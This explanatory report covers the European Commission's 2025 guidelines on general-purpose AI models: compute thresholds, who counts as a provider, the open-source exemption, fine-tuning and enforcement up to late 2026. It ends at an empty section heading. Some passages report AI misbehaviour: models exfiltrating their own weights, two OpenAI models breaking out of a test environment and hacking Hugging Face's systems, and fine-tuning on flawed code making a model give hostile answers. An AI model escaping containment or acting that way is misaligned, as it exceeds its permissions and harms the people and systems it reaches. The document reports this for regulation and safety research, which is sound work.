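# The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models

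## What are the guidelines, and what force do they have?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the chapter's duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission alone enforces the chapter and bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that fail to meet their duties.

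The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. Chapter V covers the models inside such products. A firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model needs the model's developer to tell it what the model can and cannot do.

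### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with an architecture, the design for using them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The large first phase, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. The original developer or another company may then fine-tune the model by training it further, usually much more briefly, on chosen material such as legal contracts.

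A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train a model. It grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, which a chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need a little over three years to complete. At 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that the model belongs to its top class, models with systemic risk.

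### What providers have to do

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission lists what every provider must do. The provider must write technical documentation and keep it current, covering the model's architecture, the training process, the data, and the computing power and energy used. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers. It must also give a separate document, without waiting for a request, to firms that want to build on the model. This document describes the tasks the model is meant for, its inputs and outputs, what a firm needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data.

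Providers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting the notices that rights holders use to reserve their works. They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market.

Providers of models with systemic risk have all these duties and several more. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

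The guidelines add to the law on serious incidents. The Act defines the term for AI systems. In Section 5.2, the European Commission applies that definition to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the "exfiltration" of a model's parameters, whether by a thief or by the model itself.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
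|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

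### Why the Commission wrote them, and how they relate to the Code of Practice

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act in practice. Guidance on general-purpose models was urgent because the duties were due to start on 2 August 2025, and developers could not tell from the law alone whether the duties applied to them. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a "wide range of distinct tasks", but it gives no test for either. It also does not state when a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider itself. The guidelines therefore explain which models count as general-purpose, who their provider is, when open-source models are exempt, and what to expect from enforcement. The Commission drew on a public consultation in spring 2025 and on outside experts, and it showed member states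 an earlier version on 30 June.

The guidelines help companies work out whether they have duties at all. A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out voluntary measures that companies with duties can use to fulfil them. Independent experts delivered the Code on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A start-up that has trained a speech model would consult the guidelines first, and would not need the Code if its model turned out not to be general-purpose.

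Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. Signatories benefit under Section 5.1 of the guidelines if the AI Office and the AI Board, on which member states sit, have assessed the Code as adequate. The European Commission will then focus on checking that signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the matters in that chapter. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

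Companies that don't sign the Code must show by "other adequate means" that they comply, and must report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists these reports among the documents that providers must submit through a secure EU platform. The Commission suggests that non-signatories do a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. A company therefore loses nothing in law by refusing to sign, but it takes on more paperwork and, if it follows the Commission's suggestion, still has to measure itself against the Code.

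### The open-source exemption

Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some obligations, provided the model does not carry systemic risk. They need not write the technical documentation or the information for firms that build on the model, and developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that an open release already gives outsiders much of what these documents would contain. But it need not reveal what data the model was trained on or how the developer dealt with copyright, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

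The exemption has conditions, and Section 4.2 of the guidelines makes them fairly strict. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if one of these rights is missing the exemption is gone. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a cap on user numbers, above which a company needs a further licence
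- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A developer whose licence has such a term may still call its model open, but the developer has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a model must meet conditions on payment as well as licensing. It does not qualify if it is free for academics but not for businesses, if users must buy support or maintenance to get access, or if it is available only on the provider's own platform, where users pay or see paid advertisements. (A model available only in this way would fail anyway, because its weights, architecture and usage information must all be public.) The Commission also treats collecting personal data in return for access as payment, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. A developer may still sell support, plug-ins or a premium version with advanced features, as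 long as the model itself stays free and usable without them.

A licence may bar uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A developer may also verify who its users are. Another passage in the same section seems to conflict with the safety provision, because it allows no restrictions on use beyond crediting the author and sharing on the same terms. The safety provision is most likely an exception to that rule. Its scope is unclear because the Commission gives no sample clauses, so a developer with a long acceptable-use policy cannot be sure that every restriction in it would be allowed.

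### Legal force, adoption and revision

The European Commission writes in Section 1 that the guidelines "are not binding for providers", and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also writes there that it "will base its enforcement action" on the interpretation in the guidelines. A company that thinks the Commission has misread the Act may follow its own reading, but the Commission could then open proceedings and fine it, and the company would have to persuade the Court. Following the guidelines does not guarantee protection either, because the Commission can still assess each case individually. The guidelines also do not cover other EU laws, such as those on liability.

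Under Section 6, the Commission will review the guidelines when experience, a court ruling, or changes in technology or the market make that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them.

The guidelines, numbered C(2025) 5045, are dated 18 July 2025, but on that day the Commission only approved the content of a draft, as the title of the covering document states. The Commission commonly does this while translations are pending and formally adopts the text once they are ready. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers the text in all 24 official languages, still with the July 2025 date and no separate date of adoption. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models*, lists 18 July 2025 as the date of both adoption and publication.

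Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client note, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one paragraph and 28 April 2026 in another. The first date looks like a mistake for 18 July 2025. The April date might reflect a later formal step or a web page update, but the Commission's own pages do not support it, and the note summarises the rules in the 2025 text. As of spring 2026, the Commission's download page listed no revised version.

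### Enforcement so far

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise providers for neglecting them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office held informal talks, and the Commission promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Only providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027.

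The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion is therefore EUR 600 million. The fixed sum is higher for any company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

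The EU had meanwhile amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law applicable from 27 July 2026, but did not change this timetable. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown lists no change to the duties of model providers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), which covers the Commission's announcement of 31 July, also reports that enforcement for general-purpose models starts on schedule while the high-risk rules are delayed.

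Enforcement began days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, pointed out how few people the Commission had to evaluate such models. In a help-desk answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission stressed that technical dialogues with providers remain the "first tool of choice" and that its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes one channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider and another for whistleblowers.

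The AI Office took formal action within weeks, sending out its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties.

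Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name these developers, and said that others received no such request because the Commission was already in close contact with those companies. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, including developers that had not published their training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and can fine the company if it still does not answer.

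The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said of extreme cases that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after attacks by AI (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). Its questions to the two companies about safety incidents were still among the main items in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November (Uuk, 2026). None of these reports mentions a fine or a model that the Commission has ordered off the market.

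## Which models are covered, and how is their training compute counted?

Training compute is the first test of whether a model is general-purpose and whether it carries systemic risk. The Commission chose the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, while the Act sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk.

### The 10^23 criterion

In Section 2.1, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video. This criterion is indicative, meaning that it normally determines whether a model is general-purpose, but evidence about the particular model can override it.

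The Act defines general-purpose AI models by how many different tasks they can do well. The Commission decided that these models vary too much for a precise list of tasks, and it wanted a test that many companies could apply easily, so it used training compute. It started from a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Compute reflects both the parameters and the data, so the Commission could set one threshold instead of two.

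To find the figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models, which it does not name, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters (Annex A.3). The estimates for seven of them were between about 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate for the eighth, which has the most parameters, was only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because its developer trained it on comparatively little data. That model falls short of the criterion even though it has well over the recital's billion parameters. The Commission had first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after it dropped non-commercial research models from its sample.

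The language requirement rests on the Commission's view that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Image and video generators usually do fewer things, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce many kinds of images and video.

Exceptions work in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model that misses it is general-purpose if it is in fact broadly capable. The Commission gives these examples, among others:

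| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text from the internet | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can do few tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics are speech | No, if it can only make music |
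| Raising the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, it generates images | No, if it can only do that |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

Whenever the criterion and the outcome differ in these examples, the rules do not cover the model. The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the criterion but is still covered, so the developer of a small but versatile model has little guidance. The image example is also odd, because a tool that sharpens photographs does not turn text into images and so arguably fails the criterion.

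### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3.

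A provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Developers plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts (Section 2.3.2). If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total, because any further training they do also counts. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold when its provider adds another 2 × 10^24. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it.

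*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that a developer can be said to know it will cross the threshold when it commits its chips to the run, typically between a few days and two weeks before training. A notice this early is of limited use for judging risk because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. The report therefore recommends a fuller submission once training is complete.

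A provider can use the notification to contest its model's classification as posing systemic risk, but must supply evidence (Section 2.3.3). It can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as the model's size, data and expected use of tools. The European Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case now than it would have had in 2023.

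A provider cannot get an exemption because of its safeguards, whether it has already built them or only plans to. For example, it cannot argue that its model poses no systemic risk because a filter will block dangerous requests. The Commission considers the filter a way of managing a risk that still exists, and the provider can count it towards its duty to reduce risk. This seems right, since a provider could otherwise avoid supervision of its safeguards by promising to have some.

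A provider that contests its model's classification must still meet the safety duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the facts change substantially after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission may reverse its decision.

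The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, only one of which concerns compute (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). Another possible ground is reach. In a proposal for the Commission, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that even an unremarkable model could do harm if millions of people rely on its biased or misleading answers every day.

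A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission may also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. In that case, the duties apply retroactively from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider risks a fine.

### Counting the operations

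Providers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the use of the chips. For many large language models, the design method comes down to one formula (Annex A.2):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

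6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

If this model generates text, it is normally general-purpose. It would need about sixteen times as much compute to reach 10^25.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues count only those parameters. The formula also leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

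The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed that the chips reach on average. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

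This company has to notify the Commission. It can't lower the figure by training with shorter, less precise numbers, because every operation counts equally.

Providers count compute differently for the two thresholds (Annex A.1). For the 10^23 threshold, they count only the computation that directly updates the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative compute, which in general includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer builds on existing weights or merges several models, the compute that went into those weights counts as well.

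Cumulative compute also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded data count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. Generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues, so generation took more than 99% of the compute.

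The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- evaluations and adversarial testing
- experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something
- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training
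- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

A distilled model's training compute excludes the compute used to train its parent model, but includes the compute used to generate the parent's answers if the resulting data are private.

An estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. This standard is demanding, since the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average when Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models. They recommended that providers report both figures and use the geometric mean, but the Commission lets providers choose either method. The Annex also has no rule for estimates close to a threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could be within the margin and still have used 1.17 × 10^25.

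### Compute as a proxy for capability

Before the Commission wrote its guidelines, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* for using training compute as a first filter because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The argument about timing is hard to rebut, because a regulator that wants notice before training has no model to test and has to rely on something the developer knows in advance.

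Training compute is correlated with capability, but only loosely. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to predict the next token better. Compute also helps to predict average scores across many tasks, but it predicts scores on any single task poorly. In one study they describe, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Small models improved in this way still seem to lack the broad reasoning ability of large ones, which gives some support to using compute to identify general-purpose models.

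Distillation is a more serious problem. A developer could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and release a smaller model that learned from it. If the smaller model's own count stayed below 10^25, it would fall outside the Act's presumption of systemic risk, even though much of its ability came from the larger run. But counting the parent's training compute could put many modest models in the systemic-risk category.

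The count also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on hard problems by working through them at length before answering, which adds nothing to their training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the EU, US and UK compute thresholds all ignore this run-time compute. The paper draws on earlier work that identified four ways for a developer to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at run time. The Commission's rule on existing weights seems to cover most of the first three, but not the last. Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful for picking out models that need a closer look.

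*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that regulators also depend on what developers tell them. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a provider's figures from both methods with each other and with its energy use, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Cloud companies' records would be better evidence, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Outside estimates are rough. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores and checked the results against known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such checks might expose a provider that reported only a tenth of its compute, but not one that underreported by a fifth to stay below 10^25.

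A different weakness is that the language requirement can exclude specialised science models that may be dangerous. ESM3, a family of models that predict and design proteins, does not generate human language, so it fails the Commission's criterion however much compute was used to train it. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that such tools add much risk.

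They also give a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download. This looks like a mistake, because its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report would give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the small version would fail the compute test as well.

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind. But the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues think the quickest remedy is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly enough to cover ESM3, and then designate it. They also want it to revise the guidelines, for example by adding a test for models that do many distinct tasks within one field. A slower option is to amend the Act so that designation no longer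 depends on generality.

The European Commission concedes in Section 2.1 that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It argues that providers can estimate compute fairly easily and that no other measure is more suitable at present. It is still looking for other criteria that smaller companies in particular could apply easily, and it may use benchmarks later. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to any threshold based on a single measure, because the Act was meant to be neutral between technologies.

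The Commission's defence is reasonable for a first filter, as long as the Commission corrects the filter's mistakes. Providers have an incentive to point out when a threshold wrongly includes their model, but not when it wrongly excludes it. Distilled models and models that rely on run-time compute will therefore stay outside the top class unless the Commission designates them.

### How many models pass, and has the threshold moved?

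Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list that ends in mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. Many of the compute figures are estimates because developers did not publish their own. The lists include models from around the world, whether or not their developers offer them in the EU.

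Both totals must be higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models to have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models therefore covers a growing number that are well behind them. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that the AI Office could concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models.

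The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts itself, and the Act requires it to do so when technology makes that necessary. In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, and the Commission planned to brief member states in September on updating it, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026.

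By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the 10^25 threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Ansari listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September. There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model. Further work on the criteria for systemic risk was a low priority in the note that LexisNexis described.

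## Who counts as a provider, and what happens to fine-tuned and older models?

A company has duties under Chapter V only if it is the provider of a general-purpose model and places that model on the EU market. Both points are easy to settle when a company trains a model and sells access to it, but harder when the model never leaves the company that built it or when a customer trains it further.

### Providers and the EU market

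Section 3.1 of the guidelines gives examples of who counts as a model's provider. If a company pays a contractor to develop a model and then places that model on the market, the provider is the company, not the contractor. If a developer uploads its model to an online repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. If a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

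A developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Installing a copy on one customer's computers also counts, as does offering a chatbot or phone app that contains the model.

The Commission also counts models that a company uses in internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to assess loan applications would probably be covered. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it is used internally.

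The guidelines are less clear about what happens when an AI company uses an unreleased model to write code for its products, because the Commission does not explain when a process is "essential". The company could also argue that it did not "supply" the model for distribution or use, which the Act's definition of making a model available requires.

A developer can become a provider in the EU when another company sells a product containing its model there. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into a tool and sells the tool in the EU. That sale also places the model on the EU market, and the American developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. If the Canadian firm sells its tool in the EU anyway, the firm becomes the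 model's provider.

The Canadian firm would then apparently have to document training that another company did and summarise data it may never have seen. The Commission limits the duties of firms that modify a model, but it mentions no such limit in this case.

The Commission gives no example of a firm that merely puts its own name on another company's model. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that such a firm should count as the provider, because the Act already treats firms that put their name on a high-risk AI system this way. But the Act's definition seems to exclude such a firm, since a provider must develop the model or have it developed.

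### The one-third test

A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who changes a model, for example by fine-tuning it. In Section 3.2, the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

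For fine-tuning that updates all the parameters, this is roughly a test of how much data the modifier uses. The formula 6 × P × D applies to both the original training and the modification, and the number of parameters P is the same in both, so it cancels out:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

If a developer trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens, using more than 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to pass the threshold. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of contracts would use about 1/15,000 of the original compute.

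If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate this | Threshold if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
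| Without systemic risk | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the first of these models. This is well below the threshold if the firm knows how much compute the original training used. If it neither knows nor can estimate that amount, the same modification makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk. The fallback is stricter whenever the original training used more than 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, as it did for most of these models. A modifier near the threshold therefore has good reason to look for the original developer's parameter and token counts.

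The test leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If an outside firm adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the firm has used less than a third of the original compute and normally isn't a provider. Nobody then has the safety duties unless the Commission steps in. The consultation paper had a rule for this case, but the final guidelines don't. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the safety duties by splitting up development.

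Sometimes it is unclear who has modified a model, or whether anyone has. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API, the provider usually keeps the new weights, and the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the change. Companies also alter a model's behaviour with standing instructions, filters or a searchable library of documents. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting only the trained parameters and architecture as the model. On that definition, a firm that only gives a model new documents to search has not modified it. The one-third test gives the same result, because adding documents involves no training.

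### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that passes the threshold for a model without systemic risk has limited duties. Its technical documentation only has to describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative.

If the original model carries systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety and security duties. These duties are much harder to limit to the modification, because testing the modified model also tests what the original developer built.

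A firm below the threshold may still have duties under the Act's rules for AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves into a higher risk tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. According to Hacker and Holweg, a personnel department that screens a few applicants with ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't trained a model.

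### Small modifications with large effects

Fine-tuning can change a model a great deal with very little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. The competition has only 30 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gain is large. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which is at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Alibaba's original training used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the fine-tuning took less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute.

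A small amount of fine-tuning can also change a model's safety. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a later version of the study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), the rate reached 50% in some cases.

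The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user had a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. This model did not show the broad change in behaviour. The two training runs needed almost the same amount of compute, so regulators could not have used a compute threshold to distinguish between them.

The European Commission expects few modifications to pass the threshold at present, and it does not claim that the test catches every important change. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because companies may use more compute for modifications in future. Training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so the Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models alike. It also argues that a modification above the threshold probably uses enough new data to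 justify a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

This is a reasonable case for exempting most fine-tuners from the paperwork. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on 6,000 examples would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, and most of them do nothing dangerous. The reasoning on safety is weaker. The Commission imposes safety duties on modifiers above the threshold because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change affects systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, but the experiment with flawed code suggests that it often can't.

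The Commission may have some room to act on modifications that use little compute. The legal question is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, so such a modification could still make the modifier a provider if it made the model much more dangerous. But the Commission does not spell out this exception, although it does so for the 10^23 criterion, and its FAQ states the one-third figure as if it were a fixed rule. A fine-tuner reading the FAQ would conclude that it only needs to check its compute.

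### Judging modifications by their consequences or behaviour

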